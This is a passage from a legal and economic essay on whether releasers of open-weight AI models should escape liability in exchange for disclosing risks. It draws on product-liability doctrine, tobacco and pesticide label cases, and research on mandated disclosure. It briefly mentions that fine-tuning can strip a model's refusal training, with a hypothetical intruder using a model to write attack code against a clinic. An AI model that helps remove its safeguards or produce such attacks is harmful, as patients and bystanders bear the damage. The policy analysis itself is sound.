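Some American courts have not made this change and still follow the older comment. *Remove Child Before Washing*, a 2021 article in the magazine *SC Lawyer*, describes an "obvious conflict" between the two comments.

If comment l applied to weights, the result would depend on whether a safer design existed. Suppose the patient in the clinic case argues that the company should have trained the model to refuse more firmly. The company can answer that fine-tuning removes every known form of refusal training. If that's true, firmer training would not have helped, and the warning becomes a much stronger defence. Perversely, each releaser would then have a stronger defence when the whole industry is worse at making safeguards that last.

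The patient might do better by arguing that the company should have kept attack code out of the training data, if that would have worked without ruining the model for ordinary programming. The patient could also argue that the company should have offered the model only as a hosted service. The company would reply that a hosted service is a different product, since people download weights to run and change the model themselves. Texas law doesn't require manufacturers to destroy a product's usefulness to make it safe, but it is unsettled whether downloadability is part of a model's usefulness or part of its design.

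Prescription drugs come closest to a real exception. Comment k to the older Restatement protects makers of useful products that nobody can make completely safe, if the makers prepare the products properly and warn of the dangers. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), California's highest court read this as barring all design claims over prescription drugs. *Drug Design Liability* (Henderson and Twerski, 2023) counts 449 cases and 494 law review articles citing comment k by January 2015, and argues that courts should stop trying to make sense of it. It recommends the newer Restatement's rule, under which a drug's design is defective only if well-informed doctors would not prescribe it to any class of patients.

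This rule is generous to drug companies, but a regulator has normally approved the drug and a doctor has chosen it for the patient. An open-weight model usually reaches users without either check.

### Licences and people who never agreed to them

Many releasers use the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, which supplies the files "as is" and disclaims liability. Such a licence can stop a downstream user from claiming that the releaser promised a working model, but it is much weaker against an injury claim. Under section 18 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, distributors of new products cannot use disclaimers to defeat product liability claims for harm to people. Manufacturers cannot contract out of the EU's new Product Liability Directive either.

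Under ordinary contract law, a licence does not affect the rights of bystanders, who never accepted it. The Minnesota Court of Appeals (2013) quoted a definition of product liability that covers injuries to a "buyer, user, or bystander". In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court suggested that bystanders deserve more protection than buyers, because buyers have a chance to inspect the product.

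A releaser's terms can require downstream users to reimburse it for any damages it has to pay. This shifts the cost to those users if the releaser can find them and they have money. In the clinic case, the company could probably collect from neither the modifier nor the intruder. Such a term also doesn't remove the patient's claim, which only a court or a legislature can do.

### When warning an expert is enough

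A warning can sometimes defeat a claim by someone who never saw it. Most American states accept the learned-intermediary doctrine for prescription drugs, under which a manufacturer meets its duty to warn the patient by properly warning the doctor. The doctrine relies on the doctor because the doctor understands the warning, knows the patient and decides whether to prescribe. Courts have made exceptions where nobody makes that individual judgment, as in some mass vaccination programmes where people were vaccinated without seeing their own doctor.

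The sophisticated-user doctrine excuses manufacturers from warning people whose training should already have taught them about a danger. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the California Supreme Court rejected a claim by an air-conditioning technician who had inhaled a toxic gas. The gas forms when refrigerant gets hot, and technicians with his certification should have known that.

A related defence covers suppliers who sell to an expert business and rely on it to warn others. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the same court required a supplier of raw asbestos to show that it had warned the buyer or known that the buyer understood the danger, and that it had actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to pass the warning on.

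These doctrines fit some integrators. Suppose a medical software firm builds a prescription checker on an open-weight model, and the model card warns that the model confuses micrograms with milligrams. The firm employs pharmacists, has read the card, and can test the model and add a separate dose calculator. If the firm does neither and a patient gets the wrong dose, the releaser has a good argument that it warned the right party.

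The argument gets weaker as the integrator becomes less expert or harder to identify. Under the *Webb* test, a releaser would struggle to show that it relied on a two-person start-up it had never heard of, whereas a signed agreement with a large reseller would be better evidence. If the start-up used a derivative model whose publisher had deleted the warning, the start-up might never have seen the releaser's model card. Some dangers are too new for the trade to know. An ordinary hospital has little reason to suspect that fine-tuning on its own discharge letters could weaken a model's refusals, so without an explicit warning it would hardly count as a sophisticated user.

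These doctrines also don't settle whether the design was safe enough, because they cover only the duty to warn. The RISE Act starts from a similar idea about professionals but would protect developers from any claim over a covered error. Neither doctrine would help the company in the clinic case, because the intruder understood the danger but had no intention of protecting the patient from it.

### How the cigarette label became a shield

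In 1964, an advisory committee to the US Surgeon General reported that smoking was a serious health hazard. The Federal Trade Commission then issued a rule requiring all cigarette packs and advertisements to warn that smoking could cause death from cancer. Before the agency enforced the rule, Congress passed a 1965 Act that required packs to state only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The Act barred any other mandatory health statement on packs or in advertising. A second Act in 1969 changed the warning to say that smoking "is dangerous". It also stopped states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of properly labelled cigarettes.

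Neither of these provisions mentioned lawsuits. Rose Cipollone, who had smoked since 1942, sued three cigarette companies in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. The companies argued that the federal label protected them, a defence they had apparently never used before in decades of litigation. The U.S. Supreme Court partly agreed in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992).

The Court held that the 1965 Act blocked no claims for damages, because it only stopped regulators from demanding particular statements. The 1969 wording was broader, and a damages award could count as a "requirement" under state law, because a court that makes a company pay for a weak warning is in effect requiring a stronger one. From 1969 onwards, smokers could no longer claim that the companies should have put more or clearer warnings in their advertising or promotions, or that cheerful advertisements had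 neutralised the official warning. Four justices supported this reading of the 1969 Act, and it decided the case. Three others would have kept all the claims, and two would have blocked them all.

Smokers could still sue over broken promises, deliberate lies, a conspiracy to hide evidence, and careless testing or research. The companies conceded that the Act generally left them with a duty to use a demonstrably safer design where one existed. The line between a weak warning and a lie remained disputed. In *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008), smokers said the word "light" had misled them about the risks. The company argued that this was really a claim about inadequate warnings, but the U.S. Supreme Court let the case go ahead by five votes to four.

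If an AI law worked the same way, a releaser that published the required statement would not be liable for failing to say more, but it could still be liable for lying about its test results. This rule is sensible if the required statement is good, but it removes most of the legal pressure to improve a bad one. Congress took fifteen years, until 1984, to strengthen the cigarette warning again. The dangers of smoking changed little in that time, whereas people can discover new abilities in a released model within weeks.

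Congress could also have avoided giving cigarette companies this shield. Its 1986 law on smokeless tobacco stopped states from requiring their own health statements but expressly preserved claims for damages. Even without the shield, the companies would have had a defence based on the victim's knowledge. The trial jury in the *Cipollone* case found that Rose Cipollone had knowingly taken the risk and was 80% responsible for her illness, so it awarded her estate nothing. A defendant cannot use this defence against a bystander who did not know about the risk.

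### Roundup and the approved label

The newest ruling on labels is *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), which concerns the weedkiller Roundup. John Durnell used it for about 20 years, developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma and sued its manufacturer, Monsanto, for not warning that Roundup could cause cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million, but on 25 June the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that federal law blocked his claim.

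American states may not impose labelling requirements on pesticides that add to or differ from the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency had reviewed the evidence on the main ingredient in Monsanto's Roundup several times, concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer, and approved a label without a cancer warning. Monsanto then had to use that label and could face penalties if it changed the safety warnings without permission. The Court concluded that Missouri could not make the company pay for using the wording that federal law required.

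The majority also relied on what happens after approval. Manufacturers must send the EPA new information about harmful effects, the agency can demand more data or a new label, and anyone can petition it to act. The protection covers only what the agency has reviewed. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Court did not block claims by farmers whose crops had been damaged by a pesticide. The majority explained that the EPA had not checked how well that product worked.

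Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented. She argued that federal law forbids selling a pesticide without adequate warnings, even after the EPA has approved the label, so Missouri law added no new requirement. She also pointed out that the EPA had, at least six times, let manufacturers add cancer warnings for particular states without prior approval.

The ruling doesn't end all the Roundup cases. In the Daily Journal's *Bayer Roundup win expected to doom thousands of claims*, one lawyer for users put the number of pending suits at more than 60,000, and another said users can still bring claims over design, general negligence and consumer protection. Those claims are harder to pursue. In Michigan Public's *Bayer won its Roundup case* (2026), an Iowa lawyer called failure to warn "the easiest path forward" and said it was now gone. Bayer, Monsanto's parent company,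 still plans to proceed with a proposed $7.25 billion settlement, according to Fortune (2026).

*Durnell* offers little support for giving AI developers immunity in exchange for a disclosure that no agency has reviewed, though a legislature could still choose to grant it. In that case, the EPA had approved Monsanto's label, and the company was not free to rewrite it. Neither the RISE Act nor SB 3444 requires an agency to approve a disclosure, and nothing in them would stop a developer from adding a warning at any time. Pesticide law was once somewhat closer to these bills. Under the original 1947 Act, the government could not refuse to register a pesticide, and the *Durnell* majority accepted that registration then did not show that a product complied with the law. Congress gave the EPA real powers of review in 1972.

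## When information could replace liability in theory

The best case for giving immunity in return for disclosure comes from economics. If the people who would suffer a loss know the risk, judge it correctly and can act on it, they will pay more for a safer product or avoid a dangerous one. That gives companies a reason to make their products safer, so lawsuits would add legal costs but little extra safety.

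### Why informed buyers may not need liability

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, give the example of a chainsaw guard that costs $25 and saves its owner $100 in expected accident losses. Buyers who know this will pay an extra $25 for the guard, so the manufacturer will fit it even if nobody can sue.

Good information also leads people to buy a product only if they value it at no less than its production cost plus the expected harm. In another of their examples, a widget costs $10 to make and causes its owner $1 of harm on average. Without liability it sells for $10, but informed buyers add the expected harm to the price and buy only if the widget is worth at least $11 to them. With liability, the manufacturer charges $11 to cover the compensation it will owe, and the same people buy.

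Buyers do react to news of danger. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated suddenly, although a government study later found that driver error was the cause.

Some evidence also suggests that lawsuits add little safety. Polinsky and Shavell cite research on a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Its makers faced an average of two lawsuits a year in 1978–1980 and 217 a year in 1985–1987, but the vaccine did not become safer. Makers of small aircraft saw their liability costs rise about ninefold between the 1970s and the 1980s, and researchers found no drop in fatal accidents attributable to the increase. Victims and defendants together also spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that victims receive.

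This evidence covers only a few industries, all closely regulated and watched by the press. Polinsky and Shavell expect liability to be more useful for obscure products, such as space heaters from a small local manufacturer. A famous model like Kimi K3 gets plenty of outside testing, but most of the derivatives on Hugging Face are obscure, like the heaters. No regulator approves either kind of model the way one approves a vaccine.

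### How each condition can fail

Buyers often don't know a product's risks because the company hasn't disclosed them or hasn't looked for them. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary and there is no liability, companies publish good results and hide bad ones. Buyers become suspicious when a company publishes nothing, but they can't tell whether it got a bad result or never ran the test.

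Mandatory disclosure ends this silence but can also discourage testing. In an invented example, a company earns $9 million if buyers know its product is safe, $1 million if they know it is dangerous, and $4 million if they know nobody has tested it. The product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If the company must publish the result, testing raises its average earnings from $4 million to $5 million, so it won't pay for a test that costs $2 million.

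Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and a silent company earns $3 million, because buyers suspect it of hiding something. A company that tests earns $9 million after a good result and $3 million after a bad one, or $6 million on average. Testing now adds $3 million on average, so the company pays for it. Buyers hear about good results that they would never have heard about under the stricter rule. In the full model, either rule can be better for society.

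An exemption from liability for disclosed risks rewards a company for publishing bad news that it would otherwise hide. But if the company has to disclose only what it knows, a company that never tested its model gets the exemption too. Legislators can make testing a condition, though regulators can specify only the tests they think of. American bicycle rules, for example, require manufacturers to test the brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one.

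People can also misjudge a risk they know about. Suppose buyers think the widget causes $0.75 of harm instead of $1. A person who values it at $10.85 will buy it, although its full cost is $11, and lose 15 cents on average. Safety also suffers, because buyers who think the chainsaw guard saves them only $20 won't pay $25 for it. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1977 that such misjudgements generally cause markets to fail. Strict liability corrects the error by putting the true expected harm into the price, whatever buyers believe. Polinsky and Rogerson confirmed in *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* (1983) that strict liability leads to the right level of safety when buyers underestimate their losses, although companies with market power then sell too little.

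A buyer who judges the risk correctly may still be unable to do anything about it. A driver who knows that a car skids in snow can slow down, and a hospital with its own engineers can retest a model after fine-tuning, but a small clinic may have nobody who knows how. Buyers can also put pressure on a company by paying more for safety, but this works poorly when the product is free. A releaser that gives away its weights can't charge $25 more for a guard, and it benefits from a safer model only indirectly, perhaps through its reputation or its paid hosting. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that private companies currently have limited incentives to build robust safeguards for open-weight models.

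The argument fails most clearly when the loss falls on someone other than the buyer. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a pizza parlour loses business if its pizzas poison customers, but probably not if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Polinsky and Shavell therefore accept that the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers. Their scepticism about product liability gives little support to an exemption that covers harm to bystanders, such as the patient in the clinic example.

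Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) objected in a reply that customers and strangers can be hard to separate. For example, a smoker's family also breathes the smoke. The same difficulty arises when a doctor uses an AI model to treat a patient, who bears the risk but didn't choose the model.

### How much harm a disclosure can prevent

A simple formula combines these conditions:

**Harm averted by disclosure = H × s × r × u × a × e**

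- H is the harm to be expected from the model if nobody acts on the disclosure.
- s is the share of that harm that someone acting in good faith could prevent after receiving the disclosure.
- r is the fraction of those people who read it.
- u is the fraction of readers who understand it.
- a is the fraction of those who understand it and then act.
- e is the fraction of those who act and succeed in preventing the harm.

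The last four fractions should give more weight to people who control more of the risk. If one large integrator serves most of the hospitals that use a model, and its engineers study the model card, r could be high even if thousands of other downloaders never open the card.

Suppose H is $10 million, s is 0.4, r is 0.3, u and a are both 0.5, and e is 0.8. These numbers are invented, though studies in other fields have measured how many people read disclosures. With these values, the disclosure averts $240,000 of harm, or 2.4% of the total. If twice as many people read it, it averts $480,000.

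If everyone reads, understands and acts on the disclosure, it averts $3.2 million of harm. Their efforts still fail a fifth of the time, which leaves $800,000 of harm that they could in principle have prevented. The other $6 million lies outside s. It includes harm from deliberate misuse and from accidents that no recipient could have prevented. Better writing can't reduce this part, because the recipients either don't want to prevent the harm or have no way to.

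The formula leaves out fixes that a company makes to avoid embarrassment and fixes that outside researchers find later. Both could reduce harm outside s. A detailed warning could also increase harm by showing attackers what the model can do.

### When liability gives the releaser a reason to act

Suppose the releaser can take a precaution before publication that costs $1 million and cuts the expected harm from $10 million to $5 million. The precaution is well worth taking, and it prevents more harm than disclosure would even if everyone read and understood it. A releaser fully exempt from liability has no legal reason to pay for it, although it might do so out of conscience or to protect its reputation.

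If the releaser is strictly liable, its decision depends on the chance, q, that it will have to pay for the harm it causes. The precaution lowers its expected payments from $10 million × q to $5 million × q, a saving of $5 million × q. This covers the $1 million cost only if q is at least 0.2. At q = 0.1, the releaser would spend $1 million to save $500,000, so liability gives it no better reason to take the precaution than the exemption does.

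A releaser with limited money has even less reason to act. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, represents an injurer as choosing the level of care x that minimises

**x + p(x) × q × min{h, y}**

An injurer spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that would cause harm h, and it can pay at most y. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x) × h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. The injurer will choose that level only if it always has to pay for the harm and has enough money to cover it (y ≥ h).

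Suppose the $10 million of expected harm is a 10% chance of a $100 million disaster, and the precaution lowers the chance to 5%. Even if victims always win, a releaser with $20 million expects to save only $1 million (5% of $20 million) by taking the precaution, which is exactly what it costs. If victims win half the time, the releaser needs $40 million to break even.

Courts could make up for a low q by raising damages. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains that multiplying damages by 1/q restores the right incentive. At q = 0.1, a company that caused the $100 million disaster would owe $1 billion. But a larger award has no effect on a company that already can't pay the smaller one.

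*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that liability would lead commercial distributors of open-weight models to give more weight to safety. On these figures, that is true only of distributors that victims can identify, sue successfully and collect damages from, and such lawsuits face considerable obstacles.

If liability is too weak, regulators can require the precaution directly, and the releaser then has to take it whatever the value of q. But in Shavell's model, regulators don't know how much harm each company could cause, so they set one standard for all. A university lab with a harmless model might have to buy the same $1 million precaution as a company with a dangerous one. In his model, regulation alone is best when liability is very weak, and a mixture of the two is best when liability is moderately weak. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) adds administrative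 costs as another factor. A disclose-and-be-exempt rule removes liability without requiring the precaution, so it is neither regulation alone nor a mixture.

Suppose releasers will disclose only in return for immunity. Even for a legislator who doubts that lawsuits will succeed, the exemption has the lower expected cost to society only if the chance that liability works is below 6%. With the exemption, the total cost is $9.76 million, the original harm less the $240,000 that disclosure averts. Without it, the cost is $6 million if liability works ($5 million of harm plus the precaution) and $10 million if it doesn't.

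Legal costs make the exemption more attractive. Suppose q is 0.2 where liability works and 0.1 where it doesn't. Expected payments to victims are $1 million in both cases, and if legal costs equal those payments, they add another $1 million. The totals rise to $7 million and $11 million, and the break-even chance rises to 31%. This ignores any effect of the releaser's own legal bills on its decision. So a reasonable person could favour the exemption after concluding that lawsuits against releasers will almost never succeed. But Illinois has shown that a state can require disclosure without giving immunity. If such a requirement works, the exemption is no longer needed to get the $240,000 benefit, and its remaining advantages are that it saves legal costs and might encourage more releases.

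### When both the releaser and the user should take care

The best outcome often requires precautions from more than one party. Suppose users can spend $500,000 in total on testing and monitoring, which would prevent 80% of the harm within their reach. The releaser's $1 million precaution halves whatever harm remains. In millions of dollars:

| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total cost |
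|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Users only | 0.5 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| Releaser only | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Both | 1.5 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Perfect disclosure with a full exemption could lower the total to $7.3 million. Making the releaser pay for everything could lower it further, to $6 million, but users would have no financial reason to be careful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI supply chains: where several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability is likely to invest too little in preventing it.

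Shavell describes two liability rules that can encourage both the injurer and the victim in an accident to take care. Under negligence, injurers take reasonable care to avoid liability, and victims take care because they bear the remaining losses. Under strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, the injurer pays unless the victim was careless. A hospital that uses a model and suffers a loss could be the victim under either rule. If a bystander suffers the loss instead, the law could hold the releaser and the hospital each to a standard of care. But if both met their standards, the bystander would bear the remaining $3.4 million.

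Disclosure and liability can support each other. Polinsky and Shavell note that a strictly liable company may want to publish even bad news when its customers can take precautions. If a releaser has to pay for dosing errors, for example, it has good reason to warn integrators about them. An exemption from liability removes that reason and makes disclosure a legal condition instead.

Users who can't pay for the harm they cause are a harder problem. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) analyses products such as guns, whose users may injure other people by accident or on purpose. If users can pay, they should bear all the liability, because they will then be careful and demand safe products. If they can't, the best rule in the paper's basic model is for the manufacturer to cover the shortfall. This gives the manufacturer a reason to design a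 safer product and makes the price reflect the harm. Hay and Spier say that similar results hold for users who have money but are unlikely to be held responsible, as is true of many people who misuse a downloaded model.

Their result can reverse when users differ. Suppose 90 harmless users each value a product at $8, and 10 dangerous users each value it at $200 and each cause $100 of harm. The product costs nothing to make, and the manufacturer can't tell the users apart or make it safer. If the manufacturer is liable for the harm, it must charge at least $10 to break even. The harmless users stop buying, the price rises to $100, and the dangerous users still buy. Society loses $720 of benefits and prevents no harm. A releaser that gives its weights away can't raise the price, but it might stop releasing them, which would cause harmless users a similar loss.

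A negligence rule reduces this danger, because a releaser that has taken the $1 million precaution would owe nothing for the remaining harm and so wouldn't have to charge for it or withhold the model. The usual objection, which Shavell sets out, is that careful companies then do too much of a risky activity, because other people bear the remaining losses. This objection is weaker for open weights, since other people also receive most of the benefits.

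## What happened to required disclosures in other fields

For decades, the law has required lenders, doctors, sellers and restaurants to disclose their terms or risks. Researchers have therefore been able to measure how many people read a disclosure, understand it and act on it, which are quantities we had to assume for the formula in the last section. Most of the measured numbers are low. A few disclosures have changed what people buy, but the most famous of them may not have made anyone healthier.

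### The case against mandated disclosure

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) is the best-known attack on this kind of regulation, and the two law professors expanded it into a book in 2014. They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred that require disclosure. Traffic schools, for example, have to warn drivers that they may meet repeat offenders in class. Ben-Shahar and Schneider object to standard notices that lawmakers design in advance for everyone, though they accept that information can help people decide.

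A required disclosure works only if lawmakers pick the right facts, companies collect and present them properly, and readers notice, understand and use them. If each of these six steps succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed about 12% of the time.

The Truth in Lending Act, which Congress debated for eight years, gives borrowers a standard figure for comparing loans, the annual percentage rate. In research that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, 90% of consumers misunderstood how this rate relates to the interest rate that lenders quote, even though loans ought to be a favourable case for disclosure.

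Disclosure has worked no better in medicine. In one study of conversations between doctors and patients, only 9% of decisions met the researchers' criteria for being fully informed. Another team tried to teach people how their health insurers paid doctors. The researchers sent the information, phoned each person, asked simple quiz questions and repeated the material, but most people still couldn't answer more than half of the questions correctly. Laws requiring special disclosures about mastectomy increased the use of breast-conserving surgery by only 6 to 13%, and the increase lasted a year at most.

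Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". One harm is that it drives out better regulation, since a legislature that has required a notice can claim to have dealt with the problem. A rule that exempted developers from liability if they disclosed risks would drive out better regulation by design. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, advised policymakers to work out which problems need a real regulatory response and then look for one that would help.

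*Defending Disclosure*, a reply in The Regulatory Review, argues that the two professors overreach and ignore many cases where disclosure seems to work. The criticism has some merit, because most of their evidence is about what recipients learned and leaves out the problems that companies fix to avoid embarrassment. The professors mention this benefit themselves when they discuss published ratings of medical care.

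### Few people open the terms

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) collected the best data on reading. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, they tracked what 48,154 monthly visitors did on the websites of 90 software companies instead of asking people what they read. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider report that, in an earlier version of the study, the median reader spent 29 seconds on a page that averaged over 2,000 words.

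The website PC Pitstop once hid in its licence an offer of $1,000 to a user who responded. The first response came after four months and 3,000 downloads.

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 undergraduates to join a fictitious social network. About three quarters (74%) skipped the privacy policy, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken 30 minutes. People who opened the terms of service spent 51 seconds on them, when reading them should have taken 16 minutes. One clause, which Sovern reproduced in a blog post, required users to hand over their first-born child. Fortune (2016) reported that 98% of the students missed the trick clauses. This experiment is weaker evidence than the browsing records, because students joining an imaginary network have little reason to be careful, but its results point the same way.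 *Improving consumer comprehension*, a review by the Behavioural Insights Team for the British government, reports that estimates of how many people open such documents range from under 1% to about 20% across the wider literature.

In the last section's example, 30% of the people who could prevent harm read the disclosure, and it averted $240,000. If only two in 1,000 had read it, it would have averted $1,600. That rate is probably too low for a risk disclosure, because shoppers don't expect to find a physical danger in a software licence and might look harder if they did.

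Making a disclosure easier to find doesn't seem to be enough to get buyers to read it or act on it. Marotta-Wurgler, in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, used browsing records from software shoppers and found that a more prominent licence hardly increased readership. Those who did read it were just as likely to buy when the terms were one-sided.

### Shorter notices

*Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) found that none of the simplifications it tested left people better informed or changed what they did. One simplification followed the privacy field's own guidelines for clear notices, and another used a warning box to list the least expected uses of a person's data. The researchers tested six versions of the privacy notice on people who thought they were taking a survey about their sexual behaviour.

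Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that such notices are useless, and the two researchers worried that readers would distrust a result that agreed with him. So they circulated a draft of the paper before collecting the data, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*. This makes it harder to suspect them of choosing the analysis to suit the conclusion.

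Other researchers have found some benefit. Pearman, Young and Cranor (2022), in *User-friendly yet rarely read*, redesigned a consent form for an American health insurer's chatbot. The simpler wording helped people who read it understand how the company might use their data, but most users didn't read it. The two results may be compatible, because if hardly anyone reads either version, a gain in understanding among the few who do will barely change the average.

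### When disclosure made advice worse

Disclosure can also change how the discloser behaves. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which some people guessed the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. The experiment used 146 students and six jars holding between $10.01 and $27.06, according to *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, a trade article about the study.

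Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?* describes an experiment in which advisers advised guessers, who always earned more for accuracy. In one version, the advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. In two others, they earned more when the guess was high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. The guessers knew about this incentive in one of those two versions.

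Advisers whose conflict of interest was disclosed exaggerated more than those whose conflict was hidden. The people they advised trusted them less, but didn't lower their guesses enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues give two reasons for this. Some advisers exaggerated strategically because they expected their advice to be discounted, and others felt morally licensed to exaggerate because they had given fair warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments on both mechanisms.

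Other laboratory experiments have had conflicting results. Cain and Banker's *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) acknowledges that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may soften the harmful effects, but argues that disclosure has worked best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* repeated the coin-jar game with advisers who had reputations to protect. It concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

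None of these experiments involved a company warning about its own product. Strategic exaggeration has no obvious counterpart in that situation, but moral licence might have one. A developer that has published a frank list of dangers could feel entitled to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI companies, and a law that gave developers immunity for publishing the list would give them a financial reason to think the same way.

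### The restaurant grades of Los Angeles

Defenders of required disclosure usually answer sceptics by citing restaurant grades in Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a card in the window with the letter grade from their latest health inspection. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results.

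*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined inspection results and quarterly revenue for 13,544 restaurants with hospital admissions from across California. It compared periods before and after the county introduced the grade cards, and made use of the different dates on which cities within the county made them compulsory. It estimates that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more than a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

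Jin and Leslie used hospital data showing a fall in illness to argue that kitchens had really become cleaner. Higher inspection scores alone could not establish this, because inspectors might have started grading leniently once a bad grade could drive customers away.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after Jin and Leslie's study came out. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) then reexamined the evidence on illness in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. Jin and Leslie had used hospital data from 1995 to 1999 for their illness analysis. Ho and colleagues extended the records to 1983–2009 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are far more numerous than hospital cases.

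The longer records showed a huge salmonella outbreak in southern California, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch. It peaked around 1994 and was already fading when Los Angeles introduced the grade cards. In 1998, the salmonella rate fell by 41% in Orange County, which had no restaurant grades, and by 20% in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues then ran the original statistical model on the rest of southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades that year, and got almost the same estimated effect.

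The original model also relied on the false assumption that, outside Los Angeles, admissions for food-borne illnesses followed the same trend as admissions for other digestive illnesses, which served as the comparison. Food-borne admissions were falling there while the others were rising. When Ho and colleagues dropped this assumption and compared Los Angeles with the rest of southern California, they found no effect from the cards.

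In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness had fallen more in Los Angeles than in central and northern California. They found no significant difference from the rest of southern California, and suggested that the cards might have improved food safety in neighbouring counties too. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered that such an effect should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually, because inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants. Instead the drop was just as large across the whole region within the first quarter of 1998, which the outbreak explains better than the cards do.

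Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the score and revenue results. The revenue result still suggests that diners read the cards, understood them and acted on them, which is more than almost any other disclosure has achieved. But without the fall in illness, lenient inspectors could again explain the higher scores. Ho's other research found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York, according to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies disclosure rules. In the formula's terms, nobody has shown that the diners' action prevented much harm.

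*Digitizing Disclosure* reports a later experiment that supports the claim about customers. The experiment, run with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, put hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. An explicit alert on the worst restaurants reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert became less likely to receive a second one.

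### Whether a few careful readers can protect everyone

Low readership might not matter if sellers fear the few people who do read. This is the informed-minority argument. Suppose a seller makes $20 on each sale and could make $21 by adding a harsh term to the contract. A fraction x of buyers reads contracts and would go elsewhere. The harsh term pays only if 21 × (1 − x) is more than 20, so it stops paying once x passes 1/21, or about 4.8%. One careful buyer in twenty can therefore protect the other nineteen. More generally, if the seller's margin is m and the term would add g, the careful buyers protect everyone when

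**x > g / (m + g)**

Bakos and colleagues designed their study of software shoppers to test this informed-minority argument. If two in 1,000 shoppers read the terms and the seller makes $20 on each sale, any harsh term worth more than about four cents a sale to the seller would still be profitable. In the 2009 version of their paper, they concluded that their results cast doubt on the argument in this market, where courts and theorists had relied on it.

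The argument also has requirements that the formula leaves out:

- The seller can't tell careful buyers from careless ones. If it can, it will offer the careful ones better terms and leave everyone else with the bad ones.
- Careful buyers have somewhere else to go.
- They care about the same risks as everyone else.

The last requirement is the hardest for open-weight models to meet. A hospital that studies a model's test results will look for dosing errors, because those would hurt its patients and its finances. It has little reason to reject a model for being able to write code that attacks someone else's clinic. Even if every integrator read the disclosures in full, they might protect each other but not bystanders. A releaser that gives its weights away also has no profit margin to lose when a careful user chooses another model.

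Journalists, insurers and regulators can also read disclosures on other people's behalf, and one of them can reach far more people than one careful shopper. The television report on dirty kitchens led the county to pass an ordinance within a month. Yelp showed the city's existing inspection scores where people were choosing a restaurant. Ho's *Fudging the nudge* argues that publishing detailed inspection data lets such intermediaries check how well a grading system works and explain it to consumers.

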